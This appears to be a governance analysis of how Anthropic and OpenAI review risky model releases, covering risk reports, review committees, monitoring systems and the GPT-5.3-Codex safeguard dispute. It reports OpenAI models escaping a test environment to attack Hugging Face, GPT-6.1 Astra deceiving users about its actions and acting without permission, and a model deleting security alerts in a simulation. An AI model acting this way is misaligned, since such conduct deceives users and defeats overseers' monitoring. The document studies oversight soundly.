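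METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report concluded that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed on the original evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. In both cases, METR's agreement rested partly on facts that nobody had when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it supports that decision much less than it supports the conclusions about risk.

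The February Risk Report also had an internal review, which Anthropic shared with METR in a non-public document, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR's list of evidence does not name the reviewer. METR still found a basic error in the version of the report it received, where Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no".

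In April, Anthropic published a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic again gave the stress-testing team the redacted text, so the team could have reviewed the update properly, but this access doesn't show whether it did.

### A review by Claude

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report with a review by Mythos 5, one of its own models. It gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

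The review first acknowledged that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful but criticised it on three points. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data. Anthropic had also fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version.

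Mowshowitz noted that the review raised one of his own worries, that a company which knows what it will measure may end up shaping its models to do well on the measurement. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. Bowman and colleagues had also cited a lack of time the year before.

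A review by Claude can't replace one by the stress-testing team, however, because the report is about whether Claude models can be trusted. If they can't be, Claude's review would be unreliable too, just when a reliable review matters most. A model can still find contradictions between a draft and the company's records, which people can then check.

The August report also disclosed a problem that earlier reviews had not revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. The February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its risk rating for that period from very low to low. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now considers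 it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

METR was unlikely to catch this because its February review covered only automated research. The internal reviewer may also have had little chance to catch it, since the system had not logged the affected traffic for review. Reviewers who start from a finished report are good at testing its arguments but less likely to discover a hazard that its authors didn't know about.

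### How independent the stress-testing team is

The team's greatest strength is its access to information. In 2025 it could read whatever the report's authors could, while METR had to work out what to ask for and then largely rely on the answers. Other technical employees could also read the unredacted pilot report, so they could have noticed if a review ignored something important.

In other respects the team is much less independent. Anthropic employs both the reviewers and the authors and can decide what happens to their careers. Under the current policy, the team's findings reach the board only after the decision. It is unclear who manages the team's leader and whether that person also manages the people whose reports the team reviews. This matters because a manager responsible for getting the report out on time has a reason to prefer fewer objections.

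METR's access to the internal drafts provided a partial check. For the pilot, METR received the stress-testing team's unredacted draft soon after its own review began, and later the version with Anthropic's redactions. If the company had made the team remove a serious objection between the two versions, METR would have been well placed to notice. But METR's published assessment covers only the risk report, not the internal review, so it does not certify that the team was free from pressure. Sharing the draft also means the two reviews are no longer fully independent. Once METR has read the internal team's criticisms, it may look less hard at whatever the team did not mention.

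METR's freedom depended partly on Anthropic's restraint. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, and it made no changes. The two sides informally understood that the check was to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety.

### Whether any review changed a decision

Bowman and colleagues said that drafting the report and working with both review teams in 2025 led to substantial revisions to their account of how sabotage could happen, and to changes in how Anthropic trains its models. Those effects may well matter more than a different adjective in the conclusion would have.

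None of these effects was a decision to stop or delay a release. Opus 4 had been available for about five months when Anthropic published the pilot. A private review might have changed the launch plans for a later model, but there is no public evidence of it. Ziegler and Hubinger were free to disagree in writing, and Anthropic published what they wrote, so the company's decision did not bind their judgement. But their judgement did not bind the company either, because they had no veto over the report or the model, and the authors did not need their agreement to go ahead.

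The August 2026 report is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and decided not to release an internal model called Model 2, but did not slow development broadly. Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed with "low" but complained that the report in effect conceded several of his objections without changing its conclusions. He could think of several good reasons to keep Model 2 internal, including that it might be specialised for the company's own work, so the decision is not evidence that a reviewer objected.

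According to the review Claude wrote, the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The Next Web does not identify them, and it is unclear which side, if any, the stress-testing team took.

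## OpenAI's advisory group, executives and board safety committee

At OpenAI, three parties share the decisions that Anthropic leaves mostly to its CEO and RSO. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders, makes recommendations. The CEO, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then review it. These rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

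OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by 18 November. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, is therefore still the best guide to who decides what.

### From test results to a release

The framework tracks three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" threshold for more dangerous levels of ability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

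| Question | Who answers it | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model? | The SAG, which has the final word in ambiguous cases | Testing under the framework, or none |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | The SAG, after reading a Capabilities Report | A recommendation to add safeguards, to do nothing more, or to investigate further |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The SAG, after reading a Safeguards Report | A recommendation to release, a request for more tests, or a recommendation to change the safeguards or the terms of release |
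| Does the release go ahead? | The CEO or a designee | Leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and accepts any risk that remains |
| Should that decision stand? | The SSC may review it; the board may reverse it | The decision stands, or the board orders a different course |

If the model in the invented biology case belonged to OpenAI, the argument would be about the word "meaningful". A model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's staff would run automated tests with preset warning levels and send the results to the SAG. The SAG could find that the model had crossed the threshold, find that it hadn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. The framework mentions a finding of "not crossed" only for models whose automated results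 stayed below the warning levels, although its list of options is not exhaustive. A reviewer who distrusts the tests would have grounds to object, because the SAG's finding should reflect all available evidence, including how sound the tests were.

Suppose the SAG finds that the model has crossed the High threshold and that its safeguards are too weak. Altman may not release a High model unless its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But he makes all final decisions and may reject the SAG's recommendations. He could therefore conclude that the safeguards are sufficient and release the model without breaking the rule.

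### What each ruling binds

The SAG's decision is final only on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. If the SAG rules that a model is not covered, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report. A safety team can still disagree, but the ruling can limit what the team examines, so it may have no test results to support its argument.

The SAG's other findings are much less binding. They do not oblige the staff who ran the tests to change their minds, or Altman to act. OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. But the framework gives an evaluator who disagrees no right to attach a dissent, whereas Anthropic's policy at least sends the internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board.

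Members of the SAG can also be overruled, because the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The framework has no procedure for sending a minority view to Altman with the recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and members for one-year terms and decides whom to reappoint, so a member who wants another term needs the goodwill of the people whose launches the group advises on. The framework doesn't identify the members, but Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, was the chair.

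The framework also asks the SAG to recommend further steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is sensible up to a point, but Altman already has the job of weighing safety against delay. If the SAG softens its advice to limit disruption, and Altman then discounts that advice for the same reason, the company has counted the disruption twice.

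Altman's decision binds everyone's conduct, and he can make it without the SAG. OpenAI says this rule denies the group the ability to "filibuster". Otherwise, the group could block a launch by never finishing its review, without having to defend a veto. But a deadline for the SAG's advice would have solved that problem, and the rule as written also lets leadership decide before the group has considered the matter. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning when it deploys a major model, but not to disclose that the SAG advised against the release or was never asked.

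Under the framework, the SSC gets its reports and information from OpenAI's leadership, and a safety team has no guaranteed route to it. Any employee may raise a concern under a separate company policy, either about a violation of the framework or "about its implementation", so an evaluator could object to a bad judgement without having to call it a breach. This channel is wider than the one Anthropic described in December 2025. The framework commits OpenAI to track and investigate reports of noncompliance, but it doesn't specify who receives them or whether the SSC is told about them.

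### From the CEO's committee to the board's

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and made Altman a member. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman were the other two directors on it (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

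Because the chief executive sat on the committee, it could not give the board an opinion independent of management. But the heads of the safety teams sat on it too. If Madry's staff thought a model was too dangerous, he could tell three outside directors himself, although the chief executive would be present.

In September 2024, after the review, the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed four members: D'Angelo, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and a new chair, Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. Altman was no longer on it, and an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked why. The announcement also listed none of the five employees.

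This change made the committee's membership more independent of management, but the committee now had to get its information from people who were not members. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. It would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This gives those teams some direct contact with the committee but not a right to be heard, because OpenAI did not specify who chooses the representatives or whether they can ask for a meeting when they disagree with the leaders' briefing.

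The September announcement gave the SSC, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. That wording does not make clear whether the committee can order a delay by itself. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the power as the committee's own. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* does not mention delay. Under it, the SSC "can review decisions" and demand information, while the board may reverse a decision or impose a new one.

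The difference matters most just before a launch. A committee that can delay a release has time to look into an objection, while one that can only ask the board to reverse a decision must first persuade the other directors, and the model may be in use by then. OpenAI has not withdrawn the earlier promise, so the SSC may well have both powers. The company has reported that the committee reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a 2024 model, but has not reported that the committee delayed the release.

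OpenAI's statements about who approves the rules have also shifted. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the SSC would approve a new integrated framework for safety and security, with clear criteria for launches. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does for releases. The integrated framework may have been a different document, but if it was the *Preparedness Framework*, the SSC went from approving the rules to reviewing what management had approved.

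OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company complies with new AI laws, has stricter rules for its own amendment than the *Preparedness Framework* does. Material changes go to the SSC "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with reasons within 30 days. But it refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who approves a deployment. Leadership can therefore change those details more easily, unless OpenAI treats a change to them as a material change to both frameworks.

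### The undertakings of 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. As part of the restructuring, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the organisation's non-profit side.

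Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions, including the power to halt the release of models. The campaign has no obvious reason to exaggerate what the non-profit kept, but the word "supposedly" suggests it doubts that the power works in practice.

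The campaign's description covers both a right to approve and a power to halt. The power to halt is only a veto, and it depends on the committee learning of a problem in time. "Effective" approval might mean only that the company would not dare to launch against the committee's wishes.

The undertakings still give the SSC a firmer basis than the *Preparedness Framework* does. OpenAI can rewrite its own policy, but it presumably cannot release itself from a promise to a state attorney general. To enforce that promise, an attorney general would have to find out that the company had ignored the committee, and a safety researcher at OpenAI cannot enforce it personally. Even an SSC decision to halt a release would bind only what people do.

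### What happened to the preparedness team

The SAG can weigh only the evidence that reaches it, so it matters who writes the reports. OpenAI's first framework, the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, set up both the SAG and a dedicated preparedness team, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

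According to the newspaper's account, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over that work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

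OpenAI disputed this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, who had not asked for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Both sides accept that senior people now handle the work by subject, but they disagree about whether these people still amount to a preparedness team.

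The change was also less sudden than the headline suggests. A spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work. OpenAI had moved Madry, the team's head, to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role the following spring to work on healthcare. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness post in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the holder among the people who may propose changes.

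Dividing the work by subject has advantages. A biologist can judge a laboratory protocol better than a generalist can, and a single head of safety gives everyone a clear person to complain to. But risks can combine across subjects. The *Preparedness Framework* warns that a model with strong cyber abilities, if it can also act alone for long periods, could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring and so compromise the company's ability to track "all other risks". The leader for biology might rely on monitoring that the leader for cybersecurity knows to be weak. Unless the two share what they know, the SAG will have to spot the contradiction between their reports.

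The reporting line matters at least as much. If the three leaders all report to Jain, she can presumably influence what they send to the SAG. For example, if the cybersecurity leader thought a model was Critical and Jain thought it was only High, the SAG might never learn that they disagreed, because the framework gives the people who write a Capabilities Report no right to submit it unchanged. A recommendation can stay independent after a reorganisation, but only if the people who ran the tests can send on their findings in their own words. There is no public evidence that Jain has changed anybody's findings. The SAG may also seek an opinion from outside experts, which would help if it suspected a problem.

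No rule required OpenAI to consult anyone before it moved the staff. Version 2 of the framework does not name a preparedness team, and it lets leadership decide what resources the work gets. An internal audit unit on the IIA's model would be better protected, because the board must approve its resources.

### The two Astra decisions

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some work on the model. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber abilities.

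For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the update does not appear to have come in time. OpenAI may well have set a standard for Astra elsewhere. Under the 2025 rules, the SAG would have advised on whether the safeguards were good enough, and Altman or his designee would have decided.

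It is unclear whether the SSC approved the release, reviewed it without objecting, or was briefed afterwards. This is unfortunate, because OpenAI is unlikely to have a much clearer occasion for the committee to use its powers than the release of its first Critical model. If the SSC has an approval right, there should be a record of its decision.

Later in September OpenAI pulled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Jain told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

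The Journal attributed the decision to "the company", without naming a person or committee. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. That fits the framework's rule that the chief executive or a designee decides, but it doesn't show that the SAG or the SSC took part.

The episode is good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI can change a release. They found problems, the head of safety described them in public, and the model did not ship. The episode doesn't show what would happen if they objected to a model that leadership wanted to sell. It is also possible that nobody used the framework's procedure, since deception and overstepping instructions are not among the three tracked abilities. Those behaviours could still have counted under the framework, because a model with High or Critical abilities may need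 safeguards against its own misbehaviour as well as against malicious users.

### The rewrite and the word "may"

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company had decided the document no longer suited the systems it was building. The most concrete change that month was a new monitoring system, which checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost.

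OpenAI made the system compulsory for reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) on all models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. Nobody had been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A fixed requirement is safer here than a case-by-case ruling because it doesn't depend on someone correctly predicting that a particular model is dangerous.

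OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further by arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also offered some early guidelines for that documentation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. They do include a monitoring system that can pause a run automatically, without waiting for a committee. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules. How binding those rules are will depend largely on whether the framework names someone who must approve the documentation, and whether that person can refuse.

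OpenAI gave a newer account of its decisions in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It described safety reviews before each stage of a model's life and wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the SSC's oversight. Under version 2, SAG review is the normal procedure. Staff submit a Capabilities Report to the group for every covered model, and the group assesses every deployment within the framework's scope.

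OpenAI might have written "may" simply to mean that not every minor determination needs the SAG, since the statement covers more stages than the framework does, including early research. The word could also mean that managers now choose when to consult the group. "With" slightly supports this second reading, because it suggests that somebody else reaches the determination and then discusses it with the SAG. A general statement on a website does not amend the framework, so version 2 should still govern covered releases until OpenAI replaces it.

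The change would make little difference to Altman's power, because he could already decide without the SAG. It would matter more to a safety team that disagreed with him. Under version 2, an evaluator who learns that the SAG never saw a Capabilities Report can report a departure from the written procedure. If SAG review is optional, the evaluator can only complain that leadership made a poor choice and hope that somebody passes the complaint to the SSC.

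## Disputes at OpenAI over what its safety rules cover

A safety team can also lose its say if someone decides that the rules don't require a review. OpenAI has had at least two disputes over such decisions. One is about a board it ran jointly with Microsoft, and most of the evidence is testimony and press reports. The other is much better documented because it depends on the published wording of the *Preparedness Framework*.

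### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and without the safety board's clearance, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their account, which draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

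If that is right, Microsoft, not OpenAI, skipped the review. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019 and in return could use its technology in Bing and other products, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. A joint board can do little to stop a partner that already has the model from using it. Microsoft may have thought that a limited trial didn't count as a release, in which case the companies disagreed about what the board had to review. Or it may have known that it needed clearance and gone ahead anyway.

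Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described the second incident in sworn testimony, which the court heard in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Sam Altman had incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's (Ratnam 2026, *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*).

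Murati was well placed to know because she oversaw the safety teams and was OpenAI's lead on the Microsoft partnership. She now runs a competing company, but hostility alone is not a very good explanation for her account. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. A misunderstanding is possible, for example if Altman took a lawyer's passing remark for a formal clearance. It is unclear how he explains the discrepancy. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about the safety board.

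Whatever Altman meant, the executive in charge of the safety teams heard about the supposed clearance by word of mouth and discovered the discrepancy only because she asked Kwon. If she hadn't, OpenAI could have released the model without anyone having to persuade or overrule the safety board, whose members might not have known there was anything to review. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem with ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board of directors "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication".

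### Two readings of one table

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Among the requirements the *Preparedness Framework* sets for that level are "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". Internal deployment means use by OpenAI's own staff. A model that is good at hacking might get around the company's own controls, so OpenAI wanted protection in case such a model acted against its developers' intentions, even if no customer ever used it.

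The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Since January, the law had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, because the safeguards are needed only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that the model lacked this ability.

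The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework in a table column that describes the risk, as part of a warning about models that could bypass OpenAI's controls. The requirement is in the same row, but in the column beside it, which covers safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI reads the description of the risk as a limit on the requirement, while the Midas Project holds that a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to trigger the requirement.

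OpenAI's reading is plausible. It makes sense to interpret a safeguard in light of the risk it addresses, and a model that loses track of its task after an hour poses little threat to the company's controls. A critic of OpenAI had also noticed the ambiguity before the dispute began. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the safeguards might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, and added that "it's not clear".

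The appendix cited in the requirement, however, supports the Midas Project's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. The first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. If a lack of autonomy exempted a model from the requirement, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. This isn't conclusive, since OpenAI might have written the appendix with other kinds of risk in mind too, but the Midas Project's reading is the more natural one.

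Another table's entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category. Taken literally, that would cover GPT-5.3-Codex on two grounds, because OpenAI also treated it as High in biology. But the column is headed "Potential response", and the entry may apply only to models that already have long-range autonomy.

The choice of reading determines the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model lacked autonomy, but it would have had to do so in a Safeguards Report, disclose the weaknesses in its evidence, and have the SAG assess whether the remaining risk was low enough. Under OpenAI's reading, a finding that the model lacks autonomy removes the need for that report.

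### How strong the evidence on autonomy was

OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it thought the monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency towards misalignment.

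The other evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on multi-stage cyber scenarios that require planning and recovery from errors. The model solved none of them, which supports OpenAI's position. But it succeeded in 12 of OpenAI's own 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, after setting off too many alarms, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, and deleted the alerts. This skill is relevant to whether the model could get around monitoring, though it isn't evidence of bad intentions, because the model was following instructions to attack.

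Outside testers found other reasons for caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly but was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models it had tested. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. Its sabotage tests were short, though, so they don't directly measure long-range autonomy.

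OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it considered the misalignment safeguards unnecessary because the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. Weak tests therefore led to more safeguards for cybersecurity and fewer for autonomy. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it might well have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the table.

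### Who chose OpenAI's reading

OpenAI set out its reading in a note in the system card on the day it released the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and gave its "intended meaning". The company didn't say in the note who had decided on that meaning. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy, but that finding doesn't address what the clause means. The SAG may also have approved OpenAI's reading, but there is no public evidence that it did.

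Under the framework, the SAG has the final word only on whether a model is covered, and nobody doubted that GPT-5.3-Codex was. The dispute was over which safeguards a covered model needs. The framework names no one to interpret its rules on that, whereas Anthropic's policy names the RSO. The decision would presumably fall to Altman or his designee.

By publishing an "intended meaning", OpenAI also got much of the effect of amending the framework without following the amendment procedure. It promised to make the meaning explicit in a future version. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right. OpenAI may be accurately reporting what it meant in 2025, but outsiders can't check that, and a clarification is easier to trust when no finished model depends on it.

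Nobody independent appears to have ruled on how the framework should be read. Irregular, Apollo and the government institutes tested the model or its safeguards against misuse, which is different from interpreting the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's case, says Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Their objections are serious, but none of them could require OpenAI to respond. California's attorney general could, but a representative would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher's broader complaint is that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

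After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, its protections against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI said the attacking model went unmonitored because the company had underestimated it. A company that drops a safeguard because it believes a model lacks some ability risks the same mistake. The attack does not show that the February reading was wrong or that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

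### Letting the reviewer decide what it reviews

A reviewer that has its own budget, reports directly to the board and cannot be fired can still have no effect if the product team or its lawyers can rule that no review is required. That ruling is also partly a guess, because the review would produce much of the evidence needed to make it.

OpenAI's framework requires testing for any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address, so somebody has to estimate that chance before running the tests that would measure the model's abilities. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI quoted this wording when it responded to concerns security researchers raised about GPT-4.1 in 2025. The framework reduces the guesswork by explicitly covering every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but people can still disagree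 about what counts as a frontier model.

The alternative is to let the reviewing body decide its own jurisdiction. Arbitrators in many countries can do this, subject to correction by a court. In an AI company, the product team could argue that no review was due and attach its lawyers' advice, but the reviewer would decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a limited version of this power. It can decide unclear cases, but somebody first has to think the case is unclear, and staff who consider a model obviously exempt have no reason to ask. To close that gap, staff would have to notify the reviewer of every deployment, including those they think are exempt.

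With such a rule, Murati would not have needed to work out whose account of the legal advice was correct. The model would have gone to the Deployment Safety Board, along with whatever Kwon had written about it, and the board would have decided whether to review it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the rule would also have to cover disputes over which safeguards need a report. The SAG would then have decided what the clause required. It might have agreed with OpenAI's reading, especially since the company's leaders appoint its members, but outsiders would at least know who had made the decision. The rule would not have stopped the test in India if Microsoft knew that it needed clearance and went ahead anyway. Preventing that would have required control over access to the model.

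The main drawback is that reviewers may take on too many cases. People tend to blame safety staff for the harm they miss and not for the harmless launches they delay, so the staff have a reason to review every borderline case. Suppose a company makes 200 changes to its models a year, 20 of which need a week's review. If reviewers take on another 40 to be safe, they delay 40 harmless changes by a week each. They also triple their workload without adding staff, so the 20 that matter may get about a third of the attention. Overworked reviewers might make the opposite mistake and rule that difficult cases are outside their remit.

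A short deadline for deciding whether a review is due would limit the delay, provided that silence counts as a decision to review. Management would also need a way to challenge an unreasonable claim. That challenge would have to go to the board, because sending it to the executive who wanted the launch would recreate the original problem. The reasons would have to be in writing, and the launch would stay on hold until the directors answered.

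## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and its access rules for outside assessors

A reviewer who may examine a model still depends on employees who know where the evidence is, and on the company's rules about what those employees may share. OpenAI's rules became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced its terms for outside assessors working inside the company.

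### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

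Investigators in that position need someone inside the company who can tell them which records exist and what they mean. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the investigation and that Balesni says he worked on it too. The findings, which METR published in late August, revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though the investigators called their work "brief".

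Wang was better known for coining "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for it.

### The dismissals and the letter

In September, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its Astra model, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, which relays another publication's report. The leak concerned "opaque recurrence", a feature that could make it harder to monitor how the model processes a request. OpenAI reportedly asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and its security officers found that some of their conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the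 same hour and dismissed them. They deny being responsible for the leak.

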